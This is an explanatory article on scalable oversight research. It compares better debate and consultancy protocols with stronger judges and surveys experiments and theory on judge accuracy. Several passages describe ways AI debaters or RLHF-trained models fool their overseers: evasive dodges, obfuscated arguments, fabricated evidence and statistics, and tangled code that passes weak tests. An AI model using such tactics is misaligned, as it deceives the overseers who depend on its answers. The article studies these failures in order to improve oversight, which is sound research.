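# Better protocols or stronger judges: what has raised accuracy in scalable oversight experiments

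## What a judge, a protocol and judge accuracy mean here

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback on the work of a stronger AI system. They are needed because developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once they can't, they give high ratings to answers that merely look right, and the model learns to write more of those. For example, a rater who cannot follow a proof can only reward it for being convincing. An oversight method therefore has to work even when the overseer could not have redone the reasoning, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames the problem.

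The judge is the supervisor, a human or weaker model that decides which answer is right, or whether an answer is right. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks to the judge, in what order, in what format and with what evidence. Experimenters can keep the same judge and change the protocol, for example by having two models argue against each other or by requiring quotations that software has checked. They can also keep the protocol and use a better judge. Which change has raised accuracy more is in dispute, and the answer depends partly on what one counts as a gain.

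### How experiments imitate a weak supervisor

If an AI system outperformed everyone at everything, nobody could tell whether a judge had ruled correctly in an experiment. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Experimenters pick a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who mark the result at the end.

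In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version of this plan at the AI company Anthropic. They dropped the specialists and used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants never see the answer key, and judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches it. Many later experiments have kept this simplification, but *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) returns to the older measure. It has non-experts direct a model that writes software and compares the result with what expert supervision achieves.

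The design only works if the judge is weaker than the model. Bowman and colleagues had five people on each of two tasks, and on each task one of the five did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on a reading test) and also beat the model. They left both people out of the results. That was sensible for a study of weak supervision, but it means the choice of judges affected the reported accuracy before any protocol was used.

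Human judges are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a weaker language model as the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, argue before judges that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue, with eight other models and several hundred people as judges. All the experiments that use only model judges assume that a weak model makes mistakes in the same places as a person, but the title of the 2026 paper suggests that this is doubtful.

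### QuALITY, and one question under four protocols

Much of the early work used a single dataset, QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), built at New York University. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, most of them science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers who had read a whole text wrote the questions. Five other people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. A question went into the "hard" subset, which holds about half the total, if most of them got it wrong but people with unlimited time agreed on an answer. Readers with no time limit got 93.5% right overall and 89.1% on the hard subset. The best language model of the time got 55.4%, a figure that is now out of date.

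Old, obscure stories suit the purpose because the answer is almost never available outside the text, so a judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on those who have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept only hard questions about the science-fiction stories. They cut the four options to the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average.

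One of the easier sample questions that Pang and colleagues give is "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The right answer is being lost and alone, and one of the wrong answers is losing his mind. Suppose an experiment keeps only those two options and the judge has not read the story.

The unaided judge sees the question and the two options, and nothing else. It can lean on a general sense of what characters in such stories are afraid of, but it is close to tossing a coin. (Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, and other papers call it "direct QA".)

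In consultancy, one strong model has read the story, and the experimenters assign it an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks a question, the consultant replies, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge chooses an answer. A consultant defending "losing his mind" can quote any line in which Russell seems to doubt his sanity and leave out the rest. The judge then has to get the missing passage from a model whose assigned answer it undermines. Consultancy usually fails this way. Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' wrong verdicts and attributed 74% of those in consultancy at least partly to the judge's failure to extract the key evidence.

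In a debate, two strong models that have read the story each defend a different answer. Each model's job includes finding passages that a lone consultant arguing for the other answer would have left out. The version that Khan and colleagues ran has three rounds. The debaters write at the same time within a round, so neither sees the other's current argument, but from the second round on each can attack what the other has already said. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In one variant, the judge can also question either side between rounds.

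The quotations have to be checked because the judge can't look them up. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer is true.

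The proposer-and-critic format has no assigned sides. One model reads the story and gives its own answer, say that Russell fears being lost and alone. A second model says whether it agrees and why. It may well agree, which leaves the judge no dispute to settle. The judge's task also differs, because it must rule a single answer right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this format on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. In both, models write their own solutions instead of choosing from given options.

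In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater does the same and its opponent argues for the other answer.

### Hidden text and visible problems

The Russell question is a hidden-text task, meaning the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. In a visible task, such as a school mathematics problem or one of the programming problems, the judge sees everything the debaters see and is weaker only in ability. Kenton and colleagues used three hidden-text tasks and six visible ones, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) added a gap in tools by giving the debaters a calculator that the judge did not have.

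Whether the judge can see the whole problem affects what a gain in accuracy shows. In a hidden-text task, the debaters have information the judge lacks, so almost any honest channel between them should help. A gain may therefore show only that debate is good at retrieving evidence, not that it helps a judge weigh reasoning it could not have produced. In a visible task, the judge can ignore the transcript and work out the answer alone, so gains are harder to get. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between people and future systems will span many abilities at once, including reasoning and factual knowledge, and that hidden text by itself is an artificial stand-in for it. If they are right, visible tasks are the closer imitation, but they need a judge that is weaker than the debaters and still able to follow them, which has been hard to arrange.

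### What "a stronger judge" can mean

The simplest meaning of a stronger judge is a more capable model. Khan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates, and GPT-4-Turbo did best. But general capability is only a rough guide to how well a model judges. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge checked the critic's objection in some pairings and merely summarised it in others. Checking objections is a habit of judging, and not quite the same as being able to solve the problem.

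A judge can also get better at judging without improving much at other tasks. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares a model to answer questions directly but not to weigh a debate. If they are right, fine-tuning on debates would be more useful than the small number of examples suggests.

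The judge can also be a person. People bring their own opinions, and Carro and colleagues built their study around this, recruiting judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic under debate. Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training phase. They selected judges by how well they agreed with each other and how good their explanations were. They avoided using the right answers because a real overseer wouldn't have them. The 21 judges also had weeks of practice, so results from them may not hold for people who haven't been selected and trained in this way.

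Finally, several judges can decide together. Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question, and Carro and colleagues tried panels of three and seven models as well as groups of people. Taking a vote among separate verdicts changes only who decides, so it counts as a change of judge. If the panel members discuss the case first, there are also new rules about who speaks and when, so one could equally call it a change of protocol.

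### Two kinds of gain and three ways to state them

Write A(P, J) for the accuracy of judge J under protocol P, with the same questions and the same debaters throughout. The protocol gain is the change in accuracy when the protocol changes and the judge stays the same:

A(P₂, J) − A(P₁, J)

The judge gain is the change when the judge changes and the protocol stays the same:

A(P, J₂) − A(P, J₁)

The debaters have to stay fixed because better debaters can also raise accuracy, and that increase would otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a better protocol or a stronger judge. A protocol gain depends on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative format beat debate with the weakest judges and lost to it with stronger ones. A judge gain likewise depends on the protocol.

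Each kind of gain can be stated in at least three ways. The first is the difference in percentage points. The second is the share of errors removed, which is that difference divided by the starting error rate. For example, Khan and colleagues report that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge added 4 points, which removed 19% of its errors. The third is the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

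Take two invented gains, a rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 80% to 90%.

| Rise in accuracy | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 25/50 = 50% | ln 3 − ln 1 = 1.10 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81 |

The rise from 50% is two and a half times as large as the rise from 80% in percentage points, equal in share of errors removed, and larger by a much smaller margin in log-odds. A small change in the figures can alter this order. If the judge who began at 80% had reached 93%, that rise would remove 65% of the errors and add 1.20 to the log-odds. It would then be the larger rise on both of those measures, though only about half as large in points.

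No single measure is the correct one. Points count the extra correct verdicts per hundred, which someone labelling training data may care about. The share of errors removed suits cases where each mistake is serious. Log-odds allow for the smaller room for improvement near the top, but they are unstable there because at 99% accuracy a couple of questions either way change the result a good deal. The choice of measure matters when comparing protocols with judges because the two kinds of gain often start from different accuracies. A protocol tested on a judge near 50% can gain up to 50 points, while a better judge tested on top of a working protocol may have only 15 left to gain.

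### Gains over what?

The measured gain from a protocol depends on the baseline. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Debate therefore raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with unaided judges, but by 10 compared with consultancy.

Unaided accuracy is how well the judge does without help. It is easy to beat in hidden-text tasks, because the unaided judge can't see the text. In visible tasks it is harder to beat, and a protocol that doesn't beat it has added nothing for that judge. "Unaided" is ambiguous when the judge must rule on one answer that a model has written. Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" to mean that the judge solves the problem from scratch, which measures how hard the problem is. Their nearest equivalent to an unaided judge sees the proposed answer with no argument attached.

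Consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in consultancy. But the standard version is a weak baseline, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues remark that beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

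Open consultancy removes that handicap but introduces a different problem. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, consultants who could choose which answer to defend chose the right one on 88% of the hidden-text questions. A judge who always believed the consultant without evaluating its arguments would therefore score 88% there, and exactly 50% when the experimenters assign the sides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary protocol, "OpenTrust", in which the judge always believes a model that is free to choose its answer. OpenTrust would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, though it provides no oversight.

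They propose a different measure, the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so a model scores slightly better by telling the truth than by lying. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. Judge accuracy remains the measure the experiments have in common, but this is a good reason to distrust high accuracy from a judge who mostly agrees with the model.

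Elasky and colleagues deal with a similar problem by reporting macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it. One of their models solves 73.7% of the programming problems on its own. A judge who approved all of that model's answers would have an accuracy of about 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.42, because it would never catch a wrong answer.

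The judge with full access also reads the story, so its accuracy serves as a realistic ceiling. Khan and colleagues divide a protocol's accuracy gain over the unaided judge by the full-access judge's gain over the unaided judge, which gives the share of the gap that the protocol closes. For debate with model judges, the share was about 60%. This measure is useful for hidden-text tasks but has no counterpart in visible ones, where the judge has already seen everything.

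Carro and colleagues use another baseline, the same judge's answer before the debate. Their human judges began at 41.3% accuracy, below chance, partly because the study had deliberately recruited many who were mistaken. Debate raised their accuracy by 16 points to 57.6%. This is well short of the 78% that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached with consultancy, though those judges answered different questions and started from a different accuracy.

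## The case that a better protocol matters most

The case for putting the protocol first starts from *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two models to debate each other in front of a human judge. They claimed that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Someone who defends a false answer usually has to add further falsehoods to support it. The opponent has to expose only one of these and can pick the one the judge will find easiest to check. The judge then has to assess only the step still in dispute when the debate ends, rather than the whole answer.

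### Narrowing a claim until someone can check it

One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, a debater, Alice, claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16. (There are 6: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 7, so at least one of them is false. Her opponent, Bob, disputes a false one, and Alice has to split that half again.

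| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge rules against her because 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 splits. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have had no false half to attack.

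Irving and colleagues thought that informal questions could work in the same way. For example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate leaves out the beaches and the weather, and it ends when one side has no answer that would change the judge's mind. The judge shouldn't end it earlier just because they feel sure, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's first answer.

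### A judge who stays the same while the debaters improve

Human ability is roughly fixed, while models keep improving. If people rate answers directly, training is limited by what they can judge. In a debate, better debaters find better objections, so the same judge gets more help as the models improve. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, is good. But the novice can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end and count the score, and this gets no harder as the program gets stronger.

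"AI safety via debate" also gives a formal version, which replaces the human judge with a computer procedure that has to finish in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Working alone, this judge can solve the class of problems known as P. If it checks an answer that someone else proposes, it can settle a wider class, NP. If two debaters play perfectly over many rounds, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The prime-counting problem is one of these. The judge's ability is the same in all three cases, and only the rules change. The paper concludes that oversight could in theory be "limited only by the capacity of the ML models" and by how well people can train them. It calls the result an analogy, since it assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power.

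The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A small image classifier, trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, was right 59.4% of the time. The same classifier then judged debates in which an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it didn't. The experiment shows that a better protocol can raise accuracy without a change to the judge, but it is an easy case because the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel and searched for their moves with full access to the judge.

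The authors expected the judge's ability to matter up to "some threshold of judge performance", above which only the debaters' ability limits the result. They said that experiments would have to show whether people reach it. One of their worries was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The protocol-first view therefore depends on where the threshold lies. If most people are above it, or can get there with some practice, the remaining gains will come from better rules and better debaters.

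### The dodges and the rules against them

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that tested debate with human debaters who understood tricky physics puzzles and human judges who did not. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but free-form debates fell short of this even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. In theory, an honest debater can force the discussion onto the weak step in the opponent's argument, but that often didn't happen.

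The team kept changing the rules in response. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 account, lists each dodge with the rule meant to stop it. Five examples follow.

| What the dishonest debater does | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoids precise answers and steers away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
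| Makes claims that are each true but together mislead | Every round also includes the question of which answer the claims favour, and the opponent can take the debate there |
| Uses a word in one sense early on and in another sense later | Cross-examination |
| Returns to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next claim |
| Claims to be 99.99% sure when the honest figure is 98%, and so looks better in 98% of cases | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are, not on who wins |

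Cross-examination deals with ambiguity, which the narrowing method makes worse because each step leaves out some of the context. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4. It says that three lie between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two lie between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each statement is true on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice. Asking the debater what "between" means doesn't help at this stage, because it already knows which statement is under attack and can choose a reading that makes that statement true.

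Under the new rule, the organisers save a copy of the debater from when it made the statement. The opponent can question this copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate moved to next. If the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second statement is false. If it includes 5 in both ranges, the two numbers no longer add up to a true total. If the copy and the debater give different answers, the opponent can show both to the judge. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination also extends the formal result from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

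The team chose its rules by trying to break them in its own debates, and it had given up comparing judge accuracy against baselines. The work is therefore good evidence of what dishonest debaters do, but it does not measure how much accuracy each rule adds.

### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One dishonest strategy survived all these changes. A debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number designed to be hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test which proves that the number has factors, so it knows that one of the two statements is false. But it would have to start factoring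 the number to say which one, so it can't point to the false half as Bob always could in the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater can also claim that there must be a mistake in the proof that the test works, though it can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because finding factors is clearly the harder task. But they could build similar arguments for every physics puzzle they had studied. In such an argument, the debater asserts a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats this with new sub-claims. After ten such steps in defence of a wrong answer, the chance that every sub-claim is true would be about one in a thousand if the sub-claims were independent. Both debaters can then be almost certain that the argument has a flaw without knowing where it is.

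Honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two that the team wrote out had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, however long it was, but they now called this "overly optimistic". They would trust an argument only if it was short enough for a debater to find a flaw by searching, or so robust that a few flaws couldn't overturn it.

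A better judge would help little here, because even the debaters, who know more than the judge, can't find the mistake. The rules are therefore the natural place to look for a remedy, as later theoretical work has done.

### Prover-estimator debate

The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) made the first repair, with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can do far more. But the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Researchers therefore went back to splitting claims, despite the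 risk of obfuscation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also splits claims, but in a different way. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that sub-claim, and a human judgement settles the last round. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the one implied by his estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the size of his error, but only if she got its direction right.

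Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and she earns almost nothing.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice earns at least a fixed positive amount on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than her can hold her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward. When both conditions hold for almost all questions, a training process that settles into the right kind of equilibrium produces an Alice who answers nearly all of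 them correctly.

In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts lead only to small doubts about the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies found a drug effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. A mathematical proof with 100 steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof always fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from obfuscated ones. This is a reasonable sacrifice for safety, but it may reject many conclusions that depend on long chains of exact reasoning. The paper suggests that software could check the mathematical parts and this kind of debate could handle the rest.

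The theorem is also some way from a working method. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him. The bound on his size includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and over ten billion for ten. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version repairs by changing the definition of stability. The paper reports no experiments. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judges' verdicts, so those experiments did not show a benefit from narrowing over several rounds.

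### What the argument still needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one in which debate training makes a model honest. Elasky and colleagues point out that this case depends on debate supplying a reward people can trust, and on assumptions about how training converges, how widely the model explores, and whether the debaters can avoid obfuscated arguments. The sketch also assumes that human judges give sound answers to the questions that reach them.

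This asks less of judges than understanding the whole answer. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a research programme at Anthropic, describes a hope that every answer people rely on will lead back to "a context in which the human fully understood why that answer is correct". But the requirement is still demanding, because consistent mistakes do more damage than occasional random ones. If judges always get a certain kind of question wrong, a debater can learn to steer the debate towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves open.

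Small steps may also be hard to check. Irving and colleagues imagined a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, deciding whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. They expected readers to feel uneasy about this, even though in principle the judge needs only logic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when splitting a review into small checks helps a person who makes mistakes. Each check must be easier by enough to offset the extra chances of error. In its matrix multiplication example, five small random checks meet the error targets while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort does not, though the figures for human effort are assumptions. The paper also cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on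 individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

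## The case that a stronger judge matters most

Every protocol ends with a verdict from the judge. Debaters can narrow a disputed answer to one small claim, but that achieves nothing if the judge can't tell whether the claim is true. This is the main argument for prioritizing a stronger judge. Two others are that a stronger judge helps under any protocol and that training can teach a model to exploit a weak one. Not all the researchers who supply the evidence accept that the judge matters most, and some of them work on debate.

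### The last step

If the prime-counting debate is extended to the numbers up to 100, the correct count is 25. Alice claims 26 and, at each split, adds the extra one to her count for the half that contains 91, which many people mistake for a prime. When the debate gets down to 91, a judge who makes that mistake will side with Alice, although Bob disputed the half with the wrong count every time. Bob can add a step by pointing out that 7 × 13 = 91, so that the judge only has to multiply. But a judge who can't multiply needs a further step, and eventually Bob has nothing simpler to offer.

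Suppose a question has two options. The protocol puts the decisive point in front of the judge with probability p, the judge recognises it with probability r, and otherwise the judge guesses. Accuracy is then ½ + ½pr. With invented numbers, a weak judge (r = 0.3) under a perfect protocol (p = 1) is right 65% of the time, and no other protocol can improve on that unless it also makes the point easier to recognise. A strong judge (r = 0.8) under a poor protocol (p = 0.5) is right 70% of the time. But if the weak judge starts at r = 0.6, the perfect protocol gives 80% and the order reverses. So the argument for a stronger judge is most convincing when the judge is far behind the debaters, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

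The case for a stronger judge is also more convincing when the judge can see the material than when the text is hidden, because ability alone won't let a judge answer a question such as what Russell fears most without reading the text.

Supporters of debate accept that the judge has to be good enough, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among its conditions. They and the people who think a stronger judge matters most disagree about how hard that condition is to meet.

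### Help that doesn't depend on an opponent

Debate helps the judge only if the opposing debater finds the flaw and points it out. A critic may miss the flaw, especially if the critic is a copy of the model that made the mistake. With obfuscated arguments, neither debater can find the flaw, and a better judge probably can't either. But a judge who knows the subject may notice simpler errors that nobody has mentioned, whether the judge is reading a debate, questioning a consultant or rating a single answer.

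Today's debaters may also be poor at arguing. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that current models manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours. If he is right, judges in current experiments get much less help from their debaters than they would in theory, and have to rely more on their own ability.

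In an online reply about prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped for more studies with human participants. This is a reason for caution about any experiment in which debate seems to make up for a weak judge, since the arguments most likely to defeat that judge may not have appeared in it.

### Training a model against a weak judge

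A weak judge does more damage in training than in a single test, because the model can learn what the judge misses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when nobody asks the model to deceive.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answered QuALITY questions with two options and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The models, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it further with RLHF, and compared the versions before and after RLHF.

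RLHF normally uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from people who had no time limit, and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

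The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. On QuALITY they could see the source text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the programs they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

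| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts from Khan and colleagues | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

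Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setup, which means the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

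The models had learned several ways to get approval. On QuALITY, both versions made up evidence, but the later version's fabrications were more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also contradicted itself less, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. On the programming task, the later version wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed in full. In one example, the later version's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

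In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, which amounts to training them against a perfect judge. The models then gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is the most important result for the judge-first view because there was still no opponent or debate, and only the quality of the verdicts had changed.

### Judge or protocol?

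That run compares a flawed judge with a perfect one, which nobody has on hard questions, so it doesn't show how much a somewhat better judge would help. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary how capable their evaluators were. The first row of the table gives a small hint, because the reward model there learned from people who had no time limit, yet the evaluators' error rate rose by more than with the Chatbot Arena votes. However, the reward model may simply have imitated those people badly.

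A supporter of better protocols could also cite the study as evidence. The evaluators read one model's argument with nobody to contradict it, which is a poor protocol. Software could have flagged invented quotations, as it did for Khan and colleagues, although it wouldn't have stopped the model from quoting selectively. A critic could have suggested harder tests for the programs. Wen and colleagues call for more help for human evaluators and mention splitting up tasks, generating tests, critiques and debate. They add that most studies of these methods haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Their experiment is strong evidence that weak judges working alone are unsafe to train against, but it doesn't settle whether a stronger judge or a better protocol would help more.

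The researchers also tried to bypass the judge with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe had detected the bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, scoring 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead by accident. Developers may also miss the problem when they read a few outputs, since the same tricks work on them as on other people.

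Models have become much more persuasive since then. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) covers research with the finding stated in its title. General persuasion is not the same as getting a judge to accept a false answer while an opponent attacks it. But the finding casts some doubt on the hope that a fixed judge gets more help as debaters improve, because a better debater is also better at defending the wrong side. The outcome depends on whether models improve faster at exposing false arguments than at making them.

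### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be disastrous. They spoke at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory, and gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), an edited record, appeared on the forum LessWrong that November. They began by taking turns stating a belief while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving raised his hand high at Yudkowsky's first belief, that aligning superhuman AI is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors".

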